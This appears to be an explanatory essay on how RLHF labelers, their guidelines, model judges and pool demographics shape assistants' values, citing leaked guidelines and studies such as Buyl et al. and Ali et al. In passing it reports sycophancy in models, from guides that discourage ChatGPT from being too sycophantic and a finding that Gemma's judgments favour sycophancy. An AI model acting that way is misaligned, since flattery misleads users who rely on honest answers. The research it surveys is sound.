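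Dai and colleagues found higher agreement when labelers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which also suggests that the form of the question matters. Neither study shows whether adding one sentence, such as the one about humility, would change which answers labelers prefer.

### Published and leaked guidelines

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes in general terms how the company wants its models to behave. It announced that researchers and labelers would use the document as guidelines for creating RLHF data. Outsiders can therefore read the principles, but labelers usually work from more specific instructions for one project, and most of what the public knows about those instructions comes from leaks.

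In the best-known political case, Politico claimed that Apple had changed its guidelines for labelers on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump's election, which Apple denied (9to5Mac, *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*). The labelers worked for Transperfect, a subcontractor with a team of around 200 in Barcelona. MobileSyrup (2025) describes two sets of guidelines, one from 2024 and an updated set from soon after Trump returned to office.

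According to Particle.news's summary of the reported changes, the March 2025 version of the guidelines had a longer list of sensitive topics, including Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan, vaccines and elections, and more references to Trump. It dropped the sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". A new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", also required labelers to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

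Apple denied changing its approach and said its work followed its published principles for responsible AI. Transperfect also denied the claims and said it had received more than 70 routine guideline updates in the past year. AppleInsider took the companies' side and treated the political interpretation as a conspiracy theory.

The reported documents are good evidence that the wording changed, but weak evidence of why. A company preparing an assistant for many countries has ordinary reasons to add Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics. Those reasons don't explain why it would remove a section on systemic racism, though Apple might have moved or reworded the material. The documents also don't show whether the changes affected the model. Annotators who see a topic marked as sensitive know to take care with it, but not which of two answers to prefer.

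With seventy updates in a year, more than one a week, labels collected a few months apart may follow quite different rules. If the dataset doesn't record which version a labeler used, a reward model will treat a change in the guidelines as disagreement between people.

Meta's guidelines for contractors contain firmer rules. Business Insider published leaked excerpts, which Particle.news covers in *Meta Tightens Chatbot Rules After Leak Shows Stricter Child-Safety Bans*. The guidelines ban romantic roleplay involving minors and anything that enables or endorses child sexual abuse, but allow factual or educational discussion within narrow limits. Meta confirmed that it now uses them to train its chatbots. A labeler can apply these bans without weighing them against helpfulness, which leaves less room for disagreement than InstructGPT's three conditions.

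Microsoft's criteria for image editing seem to leave a larger gap. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) reports on internal documents that 404 Media obtained. Contractors see a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edits by the Copilot assistant, and choose the better edit. They consider whether each edit follows the instructions, preserves the parts that should stay the same and has visible flaws, as well as its overall quality.

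None of those four criteria covers whether Copilot should have made the edit. One contractor told 404 Media that many prompts were sexual and "dubiously consensual". If both edits carry out such a request, choosing the better one rewards doing it well, unless another rule lets the contractor reject both. In a reply that addressed privacy but not the labeling criteria, Microsoft said it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct.

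Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI's contractors also read real conversations. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the investigation, adds that the guides teach contractors to discourage ChatGPT from being too sycophantic or presenting itself as human. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal details before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that people also review Claude conversations, but only those of users who have agreed to help improve its models.

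According to International Business Times, one leaked document indicates that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, most of whom are unlikely ever to talk to the researchers behind their instructions. The written guidelines therefore probably matter more on these projects than they did for InstructGPT, whose researchers could answer labelers' questions themselves. The leaked documents don't identify the model that OpenAI is training this way, so nobody outside the company can compare its behaviour before and after to see whether the instructions against sycophancy work.

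## How people and models decide where the guidelines leave a choice

Guidelines settle some comparisons but leave others to whoever is judging. In the tenant's deposit example, InstructGPT's evaluation rules favoured the soft draft because the blunt one cited a legal deadline that might be wrong. If neither draft had mentioned the law, those rules wouldn't have covered whether an angry tenant should sound angry, and the labeler would still have had to pick a draft.

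Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this room to choose "discretion", after the freedom judges have when the law doesn't decide a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, they measured how labelers and models use it.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

The method starts with two answers and a list of principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm". A principle favours whichever answer follows it better. It is indifferent if both follow it equally well or if it has no bearing on them. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three situations:

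- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Suppose the principles are "be helpful", "be truthful" and "don't give legal advice". These conflict over the tenant's two drafts, because the first arguably favours the blunt draft and the other two favour the soft one. If the soft draft were also more helpful, there would be a consensus. If the drafts differed only in whether they ended with "Regards" or "Best wishes", there would be indifference, because no principle would favour either one.

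When the principles agree, the labeler has no discretion. When they conflict, the labeler has to decide which principle matters more. When none of the principles favors a response, the labeler chooses for a reason that isn't on the list, or for no reason.

A developer can't easily eliminate the last two situations by editing the list. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where no principle favours either answer, but creates more chances for two principles to conflict. A single principle that favours the other answer is enough to create a conflict, even if twenty others agree. Narrower principles conflict less often but apply to fewer pairs.

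### Measuring how raters choose

The first measure, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs on which a rater chose the answer that the principles opposed:

$$\text{arbitrariness} = P(\text{rater opposes the consensus} \mid \text{consensus})$$

The second, supremacy, is how often one principle wins when it conflicts with another. For principles *c* and *d*,

$$\text{supremacy of } c \text{ over } d = P(\text{rater sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } d \text{ favour different answers})$$

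Both measures leave out pairs on which the rater had no preference.

In an invented example, a labeler judges 100 pairs of answers. The principles are in consensus about the better answer in 40 pairs, and the labeler chooses the other answer in 6 of those, so the arbitrariness is 15%. In 12 other pairs, "be helpful" and "be truthful" conflict, and the labeler chooses the more helpful answer in 9, so the supremacy of helpfulness over truthfulness is 75%. The labeler may never have thought of putting helpfulness first as a rule.

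Buyl and colleagues combined each rater's supremacy scores into one ranking of principles, much as chess ratings turn the results of games into a ranking of players. They used the formula that links rewards to choices in a reward model. If helpfulness and truthfulness were the only two principles, helpfulness would score ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, above truthfulness. To compare two raters, the researchers calculated the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite orders, which they call the discrepancy. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

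### What labelers and models did with 21 principles

The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets: the harm-related part of Anthropic's early preference data, with 2,354 test pairs, and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. PKU-SafeRLHF's labelers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the dataset also includes a single overall preference.

Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 statements that had been starting material for a constitution written with public input. They include "be obedient", "protect free speech" and "reject cruelty". OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which answer each principle favoured, one principle at a time, and could label a principle as favouring neither.

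Between 80% and 85% of pairs were in consensus or indifferent, and the rest were in conflict. Each of the 21 principles was indifferent on more than half of the pairs in both datasets.

The table gives each rater's arbitrariness, then the discrepancy between its ranking of principles and the ranking implied by the labelers' overall preferences. Random choices would score about 50% on either measure.

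| Rater | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Labelers, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Labelers, safety only | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
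| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

Anthropic's labelers went against the consensus twice as often as Peking University's, perhaps partly because their guidelines differed. Anthropic largely let its labelers decide what "harmful" meant, while Peking University's labelers checked each answer against 19 categories of harm and had to rank an answer with none of them as safer than an answer with any. But the two projects also compared different answers to different prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the guidelines.

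The reward models' results suggest that some of the arbitrariness came from carelessness. The two models that the team trained on Anthropic's labels went against the consensus about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the labelers they had learned from. Training would have this effect if it averaged out random mistakes. On the Peking University data, the same kinds of reward model were only about one percentage point below the labelers. Either those labelers made fewer random mistakes, or most of their departures from the consensus followed a pattern that a model could learn.

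When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, labelers tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They tended to decide against helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data collected to reduce harm. They didn't favour any principle every time. In one conversation, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé and apply for jobs as a lawyer. The labeler preferred a reply that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. According to GPT-4o, "be helpful" favoured the other reply, which offered to fix the résumé. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the labeler, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the other reply.

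GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek ranked the principles in broadly similar ways on Anthropic's data, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. How closely they matched the labelers depended heavily on the dataset. DeepSeek's ranking matched that of Anthropic's labelers no better than a random ranking would, but on the Peking University data it matched the labelers' ranking as closely as those of the specially trained reward models did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and the Peking University labelers both lean towards helpfulness. The evidence that the labelers do is thin, because their overall preferences were closer to their helpfulness labels than to their safety labels by only slightly more than one standard error.

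The results for Llama and Mistral are harder to interpret. RLHF with the new reward models barely changed either model's scores, which the researchers take as a sign that RLHF may not pass labelers' priorities on to the assistant. But RLHF trained the models to write answers, and the researchers then tested them on choosing the better of two given answers. A model could learn to write as labelers prefer without getting better at choosing. Llama opposed the consensus on Anthropic's data more often than random guessing would, so it may have been bad at the task. The paper's text also describes both models as opposing the consensus more than half the time, but its table shows Mistral opposing it on only 8–9% of Anthropic's pairs.

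### The weak point in the measurements

All of these figures depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and dropped the cases where the order changed its judgment, which were 0.7% of Anthropic's data and 3% of the other dataset. The remaining judgments are consistent, but they can still be wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows that a single judgment can change how a pair is classified. A user claims that having rich and poor people is just how America works. One reply distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether the user thinks social classes are natural. GPT-4o judged that five principles favoured the first reply, including "value human equality", and that "avoid professional advice" favoured the second, although neither reply gives any. If GPT-4o had labelled that principle irrelevant, the pair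 would have been in consensus instead of conflict.

Mistakes like this also inflate arbitrariness. If GPT-4o favours the wrong answer in a share *e* of consensus pairs, independently of the labeler, and the labeler opposes the true consensus in a share *d*, the measured arbitrariness is

$$m = d(1-e) + (1-d)e$$

If GPT-4o were wrong on a tenth of those pairs, a measured rate of 28.9% would imply a true rate of about 24%. If it were wrong on a fifth, the true rate would be about 15%. The researchers justified using GPT-4o by citing the good results of such models on other labeling tasks. Having several people answer a sample of the same questions, one principle at a time, would be a more direct check.

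Buyl and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's near-perfect score is not evidence that it judges well, because the consensus it agreed with came from its own judgments. They acknowledge that deciding whether an answer rejects cruelty also takes discretion.

"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for what they measured, because the labelers weren't working from these 21 principles. A labeler at Peking University who was judging only helpfulness was supposed to ignore safety, so correct labels would sometimes go against a consensus of mostly ethical principles. The measure shows how far labelers' choices depart from one model's interpretation of this list. A developer could make it more informative by using its own guidelines and having its researchers check the model's interpretations.

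### Why better principles don't remove the choice

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can decide every case. A general principle doesn't specify which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read its terms, or how much weight to give it against other principles, so whoever applies it has to decide. For example, "avoid harm" could count against a blunt letter that upsets a landlord or against a soft one that costs the tenant the deposit.

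In Razeghi's account, different people can make the choice that the guidelines leave open. A labeler may make it while comparing answers, a researcher earlier by writing a tie-breaking rule, or an engineer later by choosing how to combine votes. The final label looks the same in each case, so a dataset can appear to follow the published principles even if much of the judgment came from elsewhere.

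Rules can move decisions from one group to another, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards did. Researchers still had to choose and weight the true-or-false statements, but a few identifiable people did this once, instead of thousands of labelers deciding one pair at a time. Razeghi's argument therefore shows that somebody must interpret the principles, but not that it must be labelers.

The argument also relies on Buyl and colleagues' finding that principles leave a large part of preference data unsettled. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs, so the size of that part depends on in how many others no principle favored either response. Some of those choices may hardly matter, like the one between "Regards" and "Best wishes". Others could matter a lot if labelers consistently prefer something the principles don't mention, such as length or confidence.

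Razeghi describes labelers who go against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles, but some may have noticed a problem that the principles leave out. A labeler's written reason could help show which happened. Razeghi and Buyl et al. both want developers to record such reasons, much as judges publish theirs.

Razeghi then argues that a test in which an assistant only chooses between fixed answers can't detect all the ways it interprets its principles, such as asking a question, refusing, or giving a cautious partial answer. Asked to write to the landlord, for example, an assistant could first ask where the tenant lives, which neither of the two drafts does. Razeghi bounds the possible error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If an assistant's own answers and a test's fixed answers are 0.3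 apart on this scale, a failure rate of 2% on the test is compatible with a rate of up to 32% in use, though the real gap may be far smaller. This limitation applies to all the model scores in the table, which come from choices between answers that other models had written.

A developer who asks people to approve principles one by one may also learn little about how they want those principles to work together as a list. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares two constitutions, which are written lists of principles for a model. When people rated the principles individually, the study found no significant difference between the two lists in overall preference or on six of seven more specific qualities, though this doesn't prove that the lists were equally good. Factuality was an important reason for choosing between the complete constitutions, but it came only tenth when people rated the 20 principles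 separately.

### Asking labelers where they judge from

Some projects deliberately leave the choice to labelers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose 3,603 labelers in five countries followed their own opinions instead of an outside standard. Labelers with unusual tastes don't break the guidelines of such a project, but researchers can't tell from the labels where those tastes came from.

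Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked people how their identities had shaped their judgments of fairness. They recruited 30 people aged 19 to 67 through Prolific and had each rate the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for skincare. The researchers had written both to raise questions about gender and fairness. Before rating them, participants listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. Afterwards they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, marked which parts of their identity had shaped that impression, and explained how. The researchers later interviewed five of them.

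Some participants changed their minds. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then reconsidered because its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Others noticed the limits of their own experience. One man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to what ethnic minorities go through. Which part of a person's identity mattered also depended on the text. One Black woman judged the job advertisement mainly as a woman, but objected to the skincare advertisement because it seemed to treat darker skin as inferior.

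The explanations also showed how two people could disagree about the same words. The skincare advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One participant wrote that the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. A majority vote would have recorded only which reaction was more common.

The study doesn't show that reflection makes labels better. Arzberger and colleagues analysed what people wrote but don't report how many ratings changed, and they had no comparison group that only read the texts twice. Someone rereading a job advertisement may notice the language requirement without thinking about their own identity. The researchers also told participants in the questions that identity mattered, which may have encouraged them to find a connection. The researchers themselves suspected that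 some answers were performative.

Reflection was also demanding for the participants. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood, and a woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some people wrote almost nothing. The researchers interpreted this as a decision not to put in more effort, but haste or confusion could also explain it. The task took 32 minutes on average, or 16 minutes per text including the introduction. Labelers on the *CHEEMS* project spent nearly as long, 12 minutes, on each three-way comparison, so time alone wouldn't rule out using the method on a small set of difficult cases. But labelers whose platforms cut pay for slow work could hardly use it.

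### When a model makes the comparison

Developers can also replace the labeler with a language model. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers write a list of principles, which a model first uses to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The developer then trains on the improved versions. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model takes the labelers' place, comparing pairs of answers and picking the one in each pair that better follows a principle.

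Anthropic has explained that the model used one principle from the list at each comparison and used every principle many times during training. If three principles favour answer A, two favour answer B, and each is equally likely to be chosen, A wins 60% of the time. A wins more often because more principles favour it, not because anyone decided that those principles matter more. A developer who writes "avoid harm" in three different wordings triples its weight, perhaps without meaning to.

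A selected principle may also have no bearing on the two answers. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, each of the 21 principles favored neither answer in more than half of the pairs. If a developer selected one of those principles at random for each pair and forced the model to choose, the model would decide more than half of the comparisons on some other basis. Anthropic used a different list, so the share in its project could have been lower, but the model would still have chosen on some other basis whenever a principle didn't apply.

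Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, gave the judging model much more guidance. They had GPT-4 score answers to about 64,000 prompts on four qualities: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each quality, GPT-4 received written descriptions of every score from 1 to 5, which served the same purpose as a labeler's guidelines. It scored four answers to a prompt together, to keep its scoring consistent, and wrote a reason for each score. But the researchers trained one of their reward models on the plain average of the four scores, so an answer could make up for a point lost on truthfulness with a point gained on helpfulness. The average applied this trade-off to every answer, so nobody had to judge it case by case.

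### How closely model judges match people

A developer checks a judging model by having people label a sample of the pairs it judged, without seeing its choices. The developer then compares how often the model agrees with people with how often people agree with one another, since a model can't be expected to match individuals much better than they match each other. The developer can also show the model each pair in both orders to see whether it favours whichever answer comes first.

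Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of three students on 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time. The students could call a tie, so random agreement would be 33% and the chance-corrected score is 0.40. Two students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time, or 0.32–0.37 after correction, so by this test GPT-4 was as good a substitute for a student as another student. GPT-4 matched the majority choice of the three students on 68.6% of pairs.

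That result is out of date, because developers now have much stronger judges. In work from 2025 and 2026, *TaP*, *HumanAgencyBench* and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* all found that models could match human judgments better than other people did. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) found a more even result. He gave several models the human raters' instructions and asked whether the claims in a summary could be traced to the source article. The models matched the human labels on 70–74% of 7,793 summaries, while human raters had agreed with each other 73% of the time. These were yes-or-no judgments of single summaries rather than choices between answers.

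Two of the models in Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, more than one would expect if they made independent mistakes. Under the error model used earlier for labelers and researchers, a model that matches people on 74% of summaries is right about 85% of the time, so two such models should agree on about 75%. This assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be wrong, and a strong skew towards one answer would raise the expected figure. Even so, the two models probably had something in common that the human raters lacked. Gehrmann concludes that they looked for similar features in the text.

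When models read the guidelines the same way, a developer gains less by adding a second judge, because it would repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A smaller model trained on human labels for this task matched the human ratings more closely than any of the general models, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with at most 0.50. It had learned the raters' habits from examples, while the general models had only the raters' instructions. This suggests that the instructions left out part of what the raters were doing, which could have been skill or a shared quirk.

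### Whose judgment AI feedback records

One view is that AI feedback removes the contractor, so the developer's text determines which response is preferred. This view has a good deal of merit. A judging model reads the full guidelines for every pair, doesn't lose pay for taking too long, and can judge old pairs again when the guidelines change. Outsiders can also read a published constitution, but they can't easily see how ten thousand contractors used their discretion, because nobody explained the individual choices.

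The opposing view is that the judging model's scores also reflect its general training text and the people who labeled its preference data. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on judgments from labelers who followed its guidelines. When another team trains a model on GPT-4's scores, the new model may pick up some of those labelers' judgments along with the team's written criteria. The team can't read the guidelines the labelers used or find out who the labelers were.

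GPT-5 and Gemini may have agreed because the instructions were clear enough to lead two different models to the same answers, or because the two companies' models had picked up similar habits. Other evidence favours the second explanation, such as the apparent preference for sycophancy that *From Constitutions to Control* found in Gemma's choices.

Cui and colleagues also showed that two models can differ under the same instructions. They trained an assistant with a reward model based partly on GPT-4's scores and tested it against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On one set of prompts, the majority vote of the students preferred the new assistant 46% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 61% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, given the same prompt as GPT-4, preferred it 74% of the time. These rates are rough because the set contained at most 100 pairs. If the assistant had learned to match a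 model's preferences rather than people's, the effect doesn't seem limited to GPT-4, since Claude preferred the assistant even more often. On another set, though, people preferred the assistant more often than either model did.

None of this traces a judging model's particular habits back to particular human labels, and published work that does so is hard to find. The second view's claim that judges have habits the guidelines didn't give them is therefore well supported, but there is much less support for its account of where those habits come from.

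A developer could measure how much its guidelines determine the verdicts by having two models judge the same pairs under two versions of the guidelines. If far more verdicts change with the guidelines than with the model, the guidelines mostly determine the verdicts. If more change with the model, choosing a judge is a decision about values, even if the developer thought it was about cost. The same experiment with human labelers would take thousands of paid judgments for each version, but with models the developer could repeat it every time it changes a sentence in the guidelines.

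## Whether a narrow pool of contractors shapes a model's values

Labelers can have habits in common that their guidelines don't cover, just as a judging model can have such habits. One worry is that a few people of similar background make most of the comparisons, and that the assistant then passes their values on to everyone who uses it. Arzberger and colleagues warn that models may inherit "false universals", averages that reflect the norms of the best-represented labelers.

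A narrow pool of contractors would shape a model's values only if they preferred different answers from the people who use the assistant, the difference survived the guidelines, and training passed it on to the model. There is good evidence that groups rate some answers differently, and some evidence that training can pass these differences on. The size of the effect in the assistants people use is much harder to estimate, because developers rarely disclose who their labelers are.

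### Who the labelers are

The best-known figures come from Ouyang and colleagues' survey of their team of about 40 InstructGPT contractors, 19 of whom replied. The respondents were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The nationality figures fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others. With so few answers from only about half the team, the shares for the whole team could have been quite different.

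The labelers varied less in age than in nationality, and all of them had passed OpenAI's entry test. The survey counted people rather than labels, so if a few labelers produced most of the labels, as in Anthropic's early project, it could misrepresent whose judgments the model learned from.

A comparable survey for a current commercial assistant is hard to find. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, wrote that all the major companies obscure the details of how they collect human feedback. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, had to use the date a labeling platform left Nigeria to infer whether Nigerians had labeled data for Meta's Llama 2. Some projects are now much larger than InstructGPT's, but a larger pool isn't necessarily more varied. Ten thousand people recruited through the same few platforms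 may still be mostly young and willing to work at the same rates.

### How training can enlarge a majority

A pool doesn't have to be unanimous to have a strong effect. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits their choices is

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The formula used earlier for hedged answers then gives the odds of A under the best possible policy. If the penalty weight *β* is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, they are

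$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{\Delta r/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58$$

The assistant therefore writes A about 98% of the time, although 40% of labelers preferred B. The table shows the results for other splits and penalties.

| Labelers who prefer A | A's share with *β* = 1 | A's share with *β* = 0.5 | A's share with *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
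| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant reproduces the labelers' split exactly. Any smaller weight enlarges the majority.

The calculation assumes only two possible answers, a reward model with enough labels to fit the split exactly, and reinforcement learning that reaches its optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. It also assumes that both answers were equally likely at first. If the starting model wrote A only 5% of the time, the same reward would raise that to about 75%. The calculation further assumes that the labelers split the same way on every prompt of this kind. If they preferred blunt letters to landlords and soft ones to grandparents, a good reward model could learn the difference instead of amplifying one preference.

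The make-up of the pool can decide which preference wins. In an invented example, 70% of younger labelers and 40% of older ones prefer a blunt letter to a soft one. If three-quarters of the pool is young, the blunt letter gets 62.5% of the votes, and with a weight of 0.1 the optimal assistant writes it 99% of the time. If only a quarter is young, the blunt letter gets 47.5% and the assistant writes it 27% of the time, though neither group's preferences have changed. With equal numbers of each, the assistant writes the blunt letter 88% of the time, even though 45% of the labelers prefer the soft one. Balancing the pool can change which preference wins, but under these assumptions the assistant still mostly follows one and neglects the other.

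### How differently groups rate the same answers

The invented labelers differed by 30 percentage points. Real groups often differ less, and it depends on what they are rating.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk with 28 models and judge them on five qualities. They recruited participants from 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match census data. Age divided participants more than any other characteristic examined, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. This suggests that the ages of InstructGPT's contractors may matter more than their nationalities. Despite the differences between groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% probability of being the top-ranked model.

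The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so benefits if developers believe that unrepresentative samples are misleading. Their participants also judged as users, by their own preferences. Guidelines might have reduced the differences between age groups.

Other projects, including PRISM and DICES (a dataset of safety ratings), publish labelers' characteristics along with their ratings so that researchers can look for such patterns. Arzberger and colleagues object that a fixed list of characteristics doesn't show which of them mattered in a particular judgment.

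Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, looked at more contentious material. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers to prompts about gender. A model without safety training had written the answers. Participants said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that an answer was toxic, helpful, emotionally aware, sensitive or stereotyped. After allowing for other characteristics, the researchers found that:

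- men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and 20.9% less stereotyped;
- conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did;
- Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did;
- people aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did.

These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than the average score. An 18% difference in odds is modest. If half the women rated an answer at or above a certain toxicity level, about 45% of the men would.

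People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the six groups the team compared. A labeler's gender or politics is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer. A developer could recruit equal numbers from every group and still, by chance, hire people with unusual views.

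A difference in ratings need not reflect a difference in values either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different people may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If one group tends to read the word differently, its ratings will differ even if everyone wants the same things from an assistant. Ali and colleagues gave their participants a definition of each quality, which should have reduced the problem, but "emotional awareness" is still very open to interpretation. The distinction matters to developers because clearer guidelines may remove a difference in interpretation but can only override a difference in values.

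### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a model trained on the ratings. They took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, such as women and men, and trained a separate copy of the same model on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They repeated this with seven models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' answers.

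Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The paper describes these gaps as three to five percentage points. The effects were limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

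Those gaps are small compared with the effect of the training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models. How the team combined the ratings also mattered more than who gave them. When it replaced the separate ratings of each answer with a majority vote, which discards how strongly people felt, the reduction fell to 0.158. Part of that drop may come from having fewer training examples, but averaging, which also leaves one rating per answer but keeps some of the information about strength of feeling, preserved nearly all of the effect (0.229).

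Black and conservative participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. One explanation is that ratings from people who are already satisfied with an answer change the model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, applies a standard of emotional awareness that may be closer to that of White and liberal participants. If so, a model that had learned exactly what Black participants valued could still get a low score. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini matched human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose standard the experts shared. A better test would be to ask each group to rate the models trained on its own feedback and on the other group's.

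All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so repeating the experiment across them shows that another model would probably react the same way, but not that another few hundred women and men would produce the same gap. Each participant rated only five of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, so the two groups' training sets probably also covered partly different material. A useful control would be to split the participants at random, train a model on each half, and measure how much the models differ.

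Even with these problems, this is the most direct evidence that a pool's make-up can change a model, because the researchers changed the raters and kept the model and training method the same. The effect was a few points on prompts likely to divide people, and it would presumably be smaller on requests to fix a spreadsheet formula.

### Whose opinions finished models resemble

An older line of research examines whose opinions a finished model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion surveys to language models and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the opinions of some groups poorly, including people over 65.

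InstructGPT's labelers were young, but that is weak evidence that they caused the poor match with older people. The internet text used to train a model also contains relatively little written by the very old, and the researchers who write guidelines tend to be young too. In addition, the survey could only match models to Americans, while most of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey weren't American.

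*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) narrows the possibilities by comparing the released versions of 11 models from before and after post-training. The researchers gave each model a demographic profile and asked it to judge texts as a member of that group would. Before post-training, a profile moved the model's judgments closer to the group's real ones, whichever group it was. Afterwards, profiles still helped for majority groups but made the match worse for minority groups, mainly when the model judged offensiveness. The researchers attribute this to stereotypes, because the post-trained models shifted their ratings further than the groups' actual opinions justified.

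The study shows that something in post-training makes models worse at representing minorities' views. It doesn't isolate the effect of labelers, because post-training also includes example answers, the developer's guidelines and, in many cases, another model's judgments. A team with a perfectly representative pool of labelers might have seen the same result if its guidelines told labelers to treat certain groups as easily offended.

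### Other sources of a model's values

A model may get its values from the text it learns from before post-training, as well as from labelers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models score words related to different values. Those built from Meta's Llama models leaned towards agency, the psychologists' term for qualities such as achievement and independence. Those built from Google's Gemma models leaned towards communion, which covers qualities such as warmth and closeness to others. The researchers found the same difference between the Llama and Gemma assistants, and between the pretrained models they were built from.

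This finding counts against the idea that a reward model simply stores its labelers' preferences. Its scores also depend on the model it started as, especially where the comparisons provide little information. Two developers who bought the same labels might therefore end up with assistants that lean towards different values. Labelers could still strengthen, weaken or redirect the starting model's lean.

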